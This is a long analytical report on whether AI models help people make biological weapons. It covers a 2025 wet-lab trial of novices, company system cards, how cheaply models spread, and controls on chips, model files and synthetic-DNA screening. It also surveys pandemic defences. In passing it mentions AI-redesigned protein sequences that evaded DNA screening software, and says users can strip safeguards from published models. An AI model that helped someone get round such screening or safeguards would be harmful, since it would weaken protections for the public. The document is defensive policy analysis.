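The result still surprised most forecasters. Before the trial ended, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 27 percent of AI users and 12 percent of the others to finish. Both figures were far too high. But the predicted ratio between them, 2.25, was within the trial's range, so the forecasters were more clearly wrong about how hard the work was than about how much AI would help. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters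 and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

The trial also provides evidence that people who are skilled at one laboratory task tend to be skilled at others. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, but assembling DNA was a separate task. Nine people both produced the virus and assembled DNA, compared with the roughly four expected if success at the two tasks had been unrelated.

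### Wrong advice

Of the 60 AI users in the trial who requested materials for assembling DNA, Hong and colleagues recorded 56 as asking for the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. At first this seemed to show that novices lacked manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute. They found that many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones.

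Only 29 of the 60 had a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded and 17 failed, a success rate of 41 percent, about double the 21 percent that the original records suggest. Planning takes no manual skill, so AI should have been most useful there, but the models often gave bad advice. If all 60 had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes, compared with 14 in the internet group. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better with their hands.

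AI can beat virologists on a test and still fail to help in a laboratory, partly because of bad advice. Experts write the test questions and include the relevant details in the right technical terms, whereas a novice has to notice which details matter and describe them to the model. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

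A project also needs many answers to be right at once. Being right 90 percent of the time would be an excellent test score, but a model that accurate would get ten independent decisions all right only 35 percent of the time. Most projects that relied on it for those decisions would fail unless somebody caught the mistakes.

Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, AI users became somewhat less confident in the models, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

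The trial may also understate how much AI could help someone who used it well. Forty percent of AI users never uploaded an image, although a model can often diagnose a problem better from a photograph than from a beginner's description. But participants who used AI more, or uploaded more images, did no better at growing cells.

### Newer models

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and handle badly worded questions much better. In the example of ten decisions, raising accuracy from 90 to 99 percent would raise the chance of getting all ten right from 35 to 90 percent. An improvement that looks small on a test could therefore make a big difference in a laboratory, provided the remaining difficulty is not the participants' manual skill.

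It is hard to run trials fast enough to keep up with new models. This trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four leading models while it was running. METR's post proposes a new trial about every six months. Active Site has planned a follow-up for late 2026, which should give the first direct evidence on whether better advice leads to better laboratory work.

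Most of the evidence on newer models still comes from tests run on computers. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), an October test of how well models plan DNA assembly, scores plans with a simulator that cannot capture every way an experiment can vary. In November, OpenAI released a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw laboratory data, because tests built on tidy published images may miss the ambiguity of everyday work, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. Both tests are closer to real practice than a multiple-choice exam, but neither shows that a person using the model would get better results.

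*ABC-Bench* (2026) describes an experiment that removed most of the manual work from assembling DNA. An AI model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot, and people passed the software's error messages back to the model until the program ran. The assembly then worked in all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to show that the method is reliable, since one that worked only 37 percent of the time would still succeed three times in a row in one case out of 20. The robot also did only one well-understood job, in a laboratory that already had the materials. But if machines take over more of the physical work, the need for tacit knowledge will be a weaker barrier to making weapons, because AI can write instructions for a machine far more easily than it can teach a person manual skills.

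AI may also reduce the expertise needed to use specialist biological software. In a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents can take the first steps in operating such tools. The researchers want further tests of whether agents can use them to design anything.

### What AI companies report

AI companies publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace rare experts, whom Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing new weapons. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, that the model had reached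 the lower threshold but not the higher one. The company came to the same conclusion three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

This is consistent with the laboratory trial, though it sounds more alarming. Anthropic was judging models more than a year newer than those in the trial, and a person with a basic technical background may know more than the trial's novices did. The company also has to decide before a trial could be finished, so it relies partly on judgement. When it assessed the earlier Mythos 5, it found the decision about the higher threshold much less clear than before, and thought the model without safeguards could ["significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors"](Anthropic).

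Expert teams spent about 16 hours working on demanding research problems with Claude Mythos 5.2, the November model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new a minor variation was. Thezvi agreed that the model had not reached the higher threshold, but wanted Anthropic to explain what score would have changed the decision.

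These decisions depend on a small number of people. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that the most important exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Adding one or two experts could change the result.

Counting only complete successes can also hide progress. *Section 2*, a summary of the tests on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that people using it wrote virology plans with 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6. Nobody in either group produced a complete working plan. If failures occurred independently and at random, a plan would have a 0.14 percent chance of containing none at an average of 6.6, and a 1.4 percent chance at an average of 4.3. The chance of a sound plan would have risen tenfold, even though every plan in a small test still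 failed. Real failures are probably not independent, however, and the averages are noisy, since Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5.

### Whether experts or novices matter more

Many biosecurity researchers think AI's help to trained people is a greater danger than its help to novices. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-term Resilience, a British research institute, told Hindustan Times that people with advanced biology degrees might be more likely to benefit from AI. They can ask precise questions, recognize bad answers and follow good ones. They also have fewer gaps in their skills, so a model that fills one may be enough. If these researchers are right, AI will make experts more dangerous before trials of novices show a large uplift.

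However, expertise does not fully protect against bad advice. Anthropic's testers found that when experts proposed an unworkable idea, the models often encouraged them and elaborated on it. One tester noted that Mythos suggested steps that would guarantee failure.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that it is a mistake to rely on novices' lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard, because the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells. But only 18 percent assembled the DNA and 12 percent produced the virus, even though they had all the materials.

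The dispute is partly about numbers that nobody knows. Suppose 100,000 experts each have a 1 percent chance of succeeding if they try, 100 million novices each have a one in 100,000 chance, and people in both groups are equally likely to try. The two groups add equally to the hazard rate. If AI doubles the experts' chance and multiplies the novices' by ten, novices become five times as large a danger as experts. But if novices start with a chance of one in ten million, experts are 20 times as large a danger as novices after the same improvements.

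Amodei's argument that skill and motive seldom occur together is a reason to worry about novices. Experts are a concern because of the scale of the possible harm, since they are more likely to be able to make something worse than any known weapon. Both concerns can be justified, because containment could fail through more frequent small attacks or through a single attack that devastates civilization.

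Better evidence about experts will be hard to get. Joe Torres, who leads Active Site, says the field lacks good data on whether AI most helps experienced laboratory workers or people who are simply very good at using AI. METR explains in a post that experts are harder to recruit than novices, that success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure, and that such work needs stricter oversight. *Active Site*, a MATS page for applicants to a research training programme, lists how much AI helps experts among the subjects the nonprofit is still considering.

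## Whether access to the new tools can be restricted

Nuclear controls depend on guarding scarce material that is hard to make. An AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and laboratories order synthetic DNA online. If governments cannot keep both from dangerous people, the premise that controls fail to keep up with technology holds for the tools that matter most in biology.

### Why powerful AI might spread by default

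In 2025 the writer Felix Choussat argued on economic grounds that powerful AI will spread unless governments prevent it. Training a model of any fixed ability gets cheaper each year, because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation. The best model still gets more expensive to train, because the leading companies keep buying more computing power, but within a few years many companies can afford to train a model that only the richest could afford before. If a developer publishes its model or a thief steals it, others can copy the file for almost nothing instead of training their own. Falling costs also make theft easier, because more companies will have models worth stealing and some will be careless.

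Prices fit both halves of this argument. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running AI models from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Meanwhile, the leading models became 3 to 18 times as expensive to run each year, because they were larger and did more reasoning before answering.

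Estimates of how quickly the computation needed to train a model of a given ability is falling vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares newer models with older ones of equal ability and finds a median fall of about tenfold a year, with individual cases ranging from twofold to 400-fold. The highest estimate, 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI.

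The table applies these rates to an imaginary model that costs $1 billion to train.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in computation | Time until it costs $1 million | Time until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7-fold | 7 years | 11.6 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10-fold | 3 years | 5 years |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

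Cheaper hardware would shorten these times a little. The 60-fold rate is the least reliable, because it depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability, and a median of the same data gives about 16-fold. No trend of this kind can last forever. Choussat assumes that progress will stop once hardware is about 250 times as efficient and algorithms 10,000 times. Even then, the two gains together would cut the cost of the $1 billion model to $400.

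### The comparison with cryptography

Choussat thinks AI resembles cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, more than it resembles nuclear weapons. Governments dominated cryptography for decades, partly because it required expensive machines. The codebreaking machines that the US Navy bought in 1943 cost $50,000 each, or about $1 million today. In the 1970s American academics published public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. British intelligence had discovered it a few years earlier and kept it secret. Publication did not end government control at once, because few people owned a computer fast enough to use the method, but by the early 1990s many people had one.

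In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption. The US government classed such software as a munition and investigated him for three years over its export. His supporters printed the code as a book, which the export rules did not restrict, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into computers. In 2000 the government largely gave up and relaxed the rules.

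A finished AI model could escape control in much the same way. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the files of the best freely available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running a finished model takes only a few chips. The comparison is weaker for training. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but someone who knew exactly how a company had trained its best model would still need the chips to do the same. Barnett estimates that a leading model requires 10,000 to 100,000 of them, and a small number of factories make nearly all the best ones.

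Encryption also works entirely inside a computer, whereas a person who gets biology advice from an AI model still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. Mid-2025 models gave novices little measurable help with that laboratory work. A government that lost control of a model would therefore still have other places to intervene.

Another difference, Choussat points out, is that encryption mainly protects people. Losing control of it did little harm, and banks and online shops needed it. This history is therefore weak evidence about how hard governments would try to keep control of something that could help kill millions. But AI is worth far more commercially than encryption was in the 1990s, so restricting it would also cost more.

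### Why the largest developers may stay ahead

Cheaper training helps rich developers as well as poor ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat a model's performance as a function of the money its developer spends on computation. Progress raises performance at every level of spending, so a given level of performance costs less (the "access effect") and a given budget buys more performance (the "performance effect"). As long as performance increases with spending, the developer that spends the most still has the best model.

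If a dangerous ability appears at a certain level of performance, the largest developers therefore reach it first, then smaller companies, and finally individuals. Pilz and colleagues want governments and developers to use the time before the ability spreads to find out what the models can do and prepare defences.

The interval could get longer because the leaders' spending is growing so fast. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training this year, a rival spends $10 million every year, and the cost of training a model with a given level of ability falls tenfold a year. The rival will match the leader's current model in two years. If the leader's budget quadruples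 every year, the model it trains three years from now will take the rival 3.8 years to match, counting from when that model is trained.

Small developers may also gain less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that better algorithms might have made very small training runs only about 20 times as efficient over a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for the field as a whole. If so, averages for the field overstate how quickly someone with a few chips can catch up.

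A lead in AI is less useful when performance on the dangerous task has a ceiling. Software has recognized handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model now adds almost nothing. Guiding someone through a known laboratory procedure may be similar. Once a cheap model does it well, that model remains just as helpful even if a better one exists elsewhere. The leader's advantage then matters only if it produces a defence, and Pilz and colleagues concede that biology may favour the attacker. Even an excellent model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly worse model.

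Not every dangerous model needs a large budget. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Controls aimed at the largest training runs could therefore miss specialized biological models.

### How far behind the freely available models are

Most people who want a powerful model can get one without paying to train it, because several companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. That gap in ability is about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

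The gap is longer in computer hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate of six to seven months. *How far behind are open models* gives a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public ones. None of these figures measures help with biological weapons, for which the gap could be longer or shorter.

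A published model cannot be recalled, and users can remove its safeguards. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same protections. A few months is long enough to fix many software flaws but not to develop a vaccine and distribute it to everyone. The delay by itself also does little to reduce the risk. If the number of capable actors doubles every five years, postponing that growth by six months lowers the hazard rate by only about 7 percent.

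The lag is this short because wealthy companies give their models away. Without those models, the $10 million rival in the example would be years behind. If a handful of companies stopped publishing their best models, that would therefore widen the gap more than any plausible change in the cost of training.

Some of the catching up comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In a 2025 paper, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much smaller model on worked solutions from its model R1. The small model then solved 73 percent of the problems from a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, which took more computing power, the model solved 47 percent.

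People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Reuters, an unnamed American official said that Washington regarded distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict distillation, but a distiller's questions can look much like any other customer's. Distillation weakens the hope that leading companies will stay ahead, because rivals can buy access to their best models and use the answers to imitate them.

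### Guarding chips and model files

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and hostile states much as governments keep fissile material from them. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They want governments to license sales of advanced chips and track where the chips go. Manufacturers could build in features that confirm a chip's location or disable it if an unauthorized user obtains it. Developers would protect their model files against spies and thieves, train models to refuse dangerous requests, and check the identity of customers who want help with sensitive subjects.

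Most of these restrictions are still only proposals. The United States does require sellers to get a licence to export its best AI chips to China, but companies largely decide for themselves how well to protect their files and check their customers.

Chips are the most promising of these control points because so few factories make them. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than those already sold, some of which smugglers have moved without records. He wants states to ban training runs above a set amount of computation and move large groups of chips into monitored data centres. Each state would also have to convince its rivals that it had no hidden chips, which could mean opening military sites to inspectors.

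Better algorithms would undermine such a limit. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and governments monitor every group of more than 100. At the rates in the table, the number of chips needed would fall to 100 in 1.7 to seven years, and the training would no longer be monitored. Governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to monitor far more people, most of them harmless. Barnett thinks that controls on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

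He therefore thinks preventing the training of a dangerous model is much easier than containing one that already exists. Even a developer who deleted every copy might have no way to prove it to a suspicious government.

### Vetted access

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can decide who uses it and for what. Under a vetted-access programme, it blocks dangerous requests from ordinary customers and relaxes the blocks for people who can show they need the restricted help. Anthropic, for example, sells its best model to the public as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organizations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model.

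These programmes bind customers through the company's terms, but the company chooses to take part and sets its own standards. Government review is also voluntary. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House has a framework for examining certain closed models for cyber risk, but it does not cover open ones.

Vetting has an advantage over publication because a company can watch for suspicious patterns and withdraw access. It should work best against the person who worries Amodei most, an angry amateur with no laboratory and no plausible reason to ask for access. It would do much less to stop a trusted expert like Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters, who would presumably have passed the vetting.

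The protection also lasts only until someone publishes a model equally useful for the purpose. If open-weight models trail by four to ten months in biology too, an applicant whom Anthropic turns away today could get similar help next year from a model anyone can download.

### Screening DNA orders

Anyone who wants to build a virus from a published sequence needs physical DNA, and most laboratories buy theirs from specialist suppliers. The suppliers screen orders by comparing them with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, they check the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA.

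American companies developed this practice largely on their own. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private developers wrote screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily. Gammack, writing from inside the industry in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning down a sale, so a supplier that skips it can take business from those that don't.

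On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening compulsory for part of the American market. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, explains the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal funding for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

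The same policy covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that verified software has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. A 2024 framework already tied screening to federal funding, but it relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance.

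The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen everybody, but they don't have to, and NTI sees little reason for a supplier with only private customers to pay for screening. A later administration could also rewrite the policy without asking Congress.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes biosecurity experts' reactions, gathered by the journal *Science*, to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the policy to make misuse harder, but found parts of the wording too vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United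 States, does not cover machines already in use, and deals with only one of several ways to produce a dangerous pathogen.

Congress is considering bills that would cover every supplier. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for such a law, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers that already screen have a commercial motive as well as a public-spirited one, since a law would impose the same costs on their competitors.

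*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American screening rules to keep their American customers, which would spread screening without a treaty. Exporters of nuclear equipment spent years negotiating common rules. The size of the American market may produce some of the same uniformity faster, but only among suppliers that want to sell there.

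Whether screening can keep up with AI depends on steady maintenance. In October 2025 researchers reported that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past screening software in computer tests. They did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the software's suppliers released fixes before the paper was published (Hindustan Times, *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*). In this case the control improved as fast as the tool that threatened it, partly because the people who found the flaw wanted to fix it.

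The aims for the next few years are modest compared with nuclear safeguards. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent screened and 90 percent of those recognized the danger, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would be detected 72 percent of the time. An attacker would not choose at random, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from knowing which suppliers might let an order through. But a 72 percent chance of detection could deter many people if detection led to a visit from the FBI.

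### How these control points compare with fissile material

Fissile material is unusually easy to guard because nobody can copy it, very few plants produce it, and a bomb needs roughly as much of it now as it did decades ago. None of the newer control points has all three of these properties.

| Control point | Can a holder copy it? | Who must follow rules now | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
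| Fissile material | No | NPT members without nuclear weapons, under inspection | Joining the treaty, and accepting the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol |
| Advanced AI chips | No | Sellers that need an American export licence | Most tracking of chips after their sale |
| AI models | Yes, at almost no cost | Customers, under the developer's terms | Vetting customers, and keeping the model's file private |
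| Synthetic DNA | Yes, with laboratory work | US researchers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Most screening of other American customers |

Of the new tools, chips are the most like uranium, because they are physical objects made in a few factories. But they have millions of lawful uses, and a user can rent them from another country. Unlike a stock of uranium, existing chips also become more powerful with each improvement in algorithms.

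Of the new tools, AI model files are the least like uranium. Inspectors can detect missing uranium, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice.

DNA suppliers can detect potential misuse more easily than nuclear inspectors can. Civilian and military enrichment look alike, but a supplier can read the sequence a customer has ordered. Suppliers can therefore refuse a few orders and fill the rest, so medicine keeps a tool it uses every day. This advantage shrinks if AI can produce dangerous sequences unlike any in the databases used to screen orders.

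The controls also protect more together than separately, so losing one raises the risk even if the others hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a would-be attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting useful help from a vetted model and a 28 percent chance of getting an order past DNA screening. If he needs both and the two are independent, he has a 14 percent chance of getting both. Once an equally helpful open-weight model appears, his chance rises to 28 percent, because screening is the only one of these controls left.

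## Defences, surveillance and global governance

If dangerous people can get the tools they need, preventing catastrophe depends on limiting the damage they do or catching them before they act. Strategists call the relative ease of attacking and defending the "offence-defence balance". It varies by type of attack, so defences may work well against a pandemic but badly against a bomb.

### When both sides spend more

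Cheaper technology helps defenders as well as attackers. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines who benefits when both sides increase their investment in the same proportion. In its models of invasions and hacking, these increases help the attacker at first and the defender later.

In the hacking model, a program contains N flaws, and the attacker and the defender search for them at random. The attacker finds A of them, while the defender finds and repairs D. The attacker can then expect to have

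usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose the program has 100 flaws. If each side finds ten, the attacker can use nine. If each finds 50, the attacker can use 25. But if each finds 90, the number falls back to nine, and if each finds all 100, it falls to zero.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever four conditions hold. First, fully protecting any one point stops an attack there. Second, a defender with enough money can protect every point. Third, a defender with less money must leave gaps that an attacker can exploit. Fourth, the attack fails if it is stopped everywhere but does real damage if it gets through anywhere. For example, France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but, partly to save money, did not fortify its border with Belgium, and the Germans exploited that gap in 1940.

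AI may be moving software along this curve. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that governments and companies rushed in October 2026 to patch two critical flaws that AI had helped to find. Attackers could use similar tools to find such flaws first. In the model, defenders have the advantage in the long run only if they find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

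Missile defence probably never reaches the stage that favours the defender. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a defender can fire only so many at once before they get in each other's way. If each interceptor hits 90 percent of the time and the defender fires one at every missile, then on average one missile gets through in an attack of ten, and 100 get through in an attack of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe were discussing attacks on a warship, but the same failure rate would be much worse for cities facing nuclear warheads. Interceptors are also useless against a bomb in a lorry. Protection from nuclear weapons therefore still depends mostly on guarding fissile material and deterring the states that already have bombs.

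### Does the balance ever shift much?

Some optimists argue that new technology has rarely changed the offence-defence balance. The share of people who died in war each year swung widely between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-term trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, but hackers still have not brought down the internet. One possible reason is that attackers usually have something to defend too, such as the land an invader has taken or a hacker's own computers.

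Nuclear weapons show why deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence. After 1945 one aircraft could destroy a city, an enormous shift towards attack, yet the death rate in war fell. Governments mostly chose not to use this new power. Other inventions have shifted the balance, at least for a time. Cannon made castle walls much less useful, and machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders in the First World War.

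The idea that attackers have something to defend applies to states and criminal gangs, but not to people who expect to die in the attack. Such people are the main worry if mass killing becomes easy.

Better defences do not always make states safer or richer. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence takes large armies and any war is large. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. A modest improvement in defence could therefore leave some states worse off. This result does not extend to pandemics, since making a disease easier to release does not reduce the number of people it kills.

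### Defending against a pandemic

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogen attacks to future work, but their conditions suggest that defence has a better chance against these attacks than against nuclear weapons. People who breathe only clean air do not catch airborne diseases, and it is at least physically possible to provide clean air in every building.

Defenders can stop an outbreak without protecting everyone. If each case infects R other people on average, an outbreak shrinks once defences prevent more than 1 − 1/R of the infections. That threshold is half when R is 2. When R is 15, roughly its value for measles among people without immunity, the threshold is 93 percent. Several imperfect defences can therefore succeed together. If R is 2.5 and cleaner air prevents 40 percent of infections, R falls to 1.5 and the outbreak keeps growing. If masks also prevent 40 percent of the remaining infections,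 R falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out.

*Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) sets out a plan for defending against deliberate pandemics. Esvelt predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to start a pandemic on their own. Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews with former weapons scientists suggest this number is too high. But most of the defences he proposes would also work against natural pandemics, so the case for them does not depend on his forecast.

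The plan's first part is delay. When Esvelt wrote, nobody had credibly identified a virus likely to cause a new pandemic, and he wanted a treaty against experiments designed to find one. He also proposed that researchers carry insurance against catastrophic accidents and misuse, and that all DNA suppliers screen their orders.

He does not expect vaccines to arrive in time. Scientists can design one within a day of reading a virus's genome, but testing, manufacturing and distribution take much longer. The G7 countries aim to have a vaccine within 100 days. In the 100 days after scientists sequenced the omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, it infected a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans. A deliberately released virus could spread even faster. For some viruses, such as HIV, researchers have never made an effective vaccine.

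Early detection would give people more time to respond. Most tests detect a particular known virus, but laboratories can also sequence all the genetic material in sewage samples and look for any fragment that is becoming exponentially more common. This would reveal a new disease even if doctors had missed it, as they did HIV for years. Esvelt estimates that monitoring all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic global network at major airports might cost only tens of millions.

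A warning is useful only if people can protect themselves. In a very deadly pandemic, the people who supply food, water and power might stay at home, and society could collapse even where few had fallen ill. Esvelt counts just over 10 percent of Americans as essential workers, including those in health care, and wants governments to stockpile powered respirators for them. He puts the price at less than $300 per person, which comes to about $100 billion for the United States even if it means every resident rather than every worker.

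Protective equipment would have to be very good. By one rough estimate, someone who shared a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious doses, and a respirator in perfect condition would still let through between one and six of them. The equipment would also have to be comfortable enough to wear all day. In 2022, no affordable design met this standard.

Unlike respirators, which people have to choose to wear, cleaner air protects them without any effort. Esvelt is most hopeful about ultraviolet light with wavelengths between 200 and 230 nanometres, which kills viruses and bacteria but does not appear to penetrate the outer layers of human skin and eyes.

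However, the light may be too weak at levels known to be safe. To stop an infection as contagious as measles from passing between people in conversation, Esvelt suggests a brightness that would expose skin to 60 times the recommended daily limit over eight hours. Lights that came on only when somebody spoke might still exceed the limit 13-fold. He thinks further studies may justify higher limits. As of 2022, nobody had tested how much the lights reduce infection in a human population.

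Cost is another obstacle. The lamps available in 2022 cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres, or $1,000 to $2,000 per worker if each worker has ten square metres. Esvelt puts the economic loss from common infections at about $2,000 per American worker per year, so the lamps would have to prevent at least half of that loss to pay for themselves. He expects cheaper LEDs to change this, but LEDs would have to become at least 50 times as efficient.

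### Britain's AI biosecurity programme

In October 2026 the British government announced a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. According to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), £100 million will go to a new laboratory and £65 million to disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, mostly as credits for using their models. According to the official announcement, carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the laboratory will be an independent nonprofit and will first work on early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments.

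Early detection fits Esvelt's plan better than the rest of this programme does. Faster vaccines would also help, but AI speeds up their design more easily than their clinical trials or delivery. Respirators and clean air could protect people before a vaccine arrives, but they are not included in the laboratory's two initial goals, and model credits will not pay for them.

Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI began a programme in May to support vetted developers of pandemic defences, and argued in June that societies must build resilience faster than AI raises the risk. Google DeepMind is working on prevention, detection and response with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company. Both companies benefit if people believe that better defences can keep up with their models, though that belief may still be right.

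### Speeding up protection

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development calls for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The case for it is that a few years can make a large difference to the risk. If a weapon appears ten years before the defence against it, and the hazard rate for successful attacks in between is 0.05 a year, the chance of at least one is 39 percent. Delaying the weapon by three years and bringing the defence forward by five reduces the gap to two years and the chance to 10 percent.

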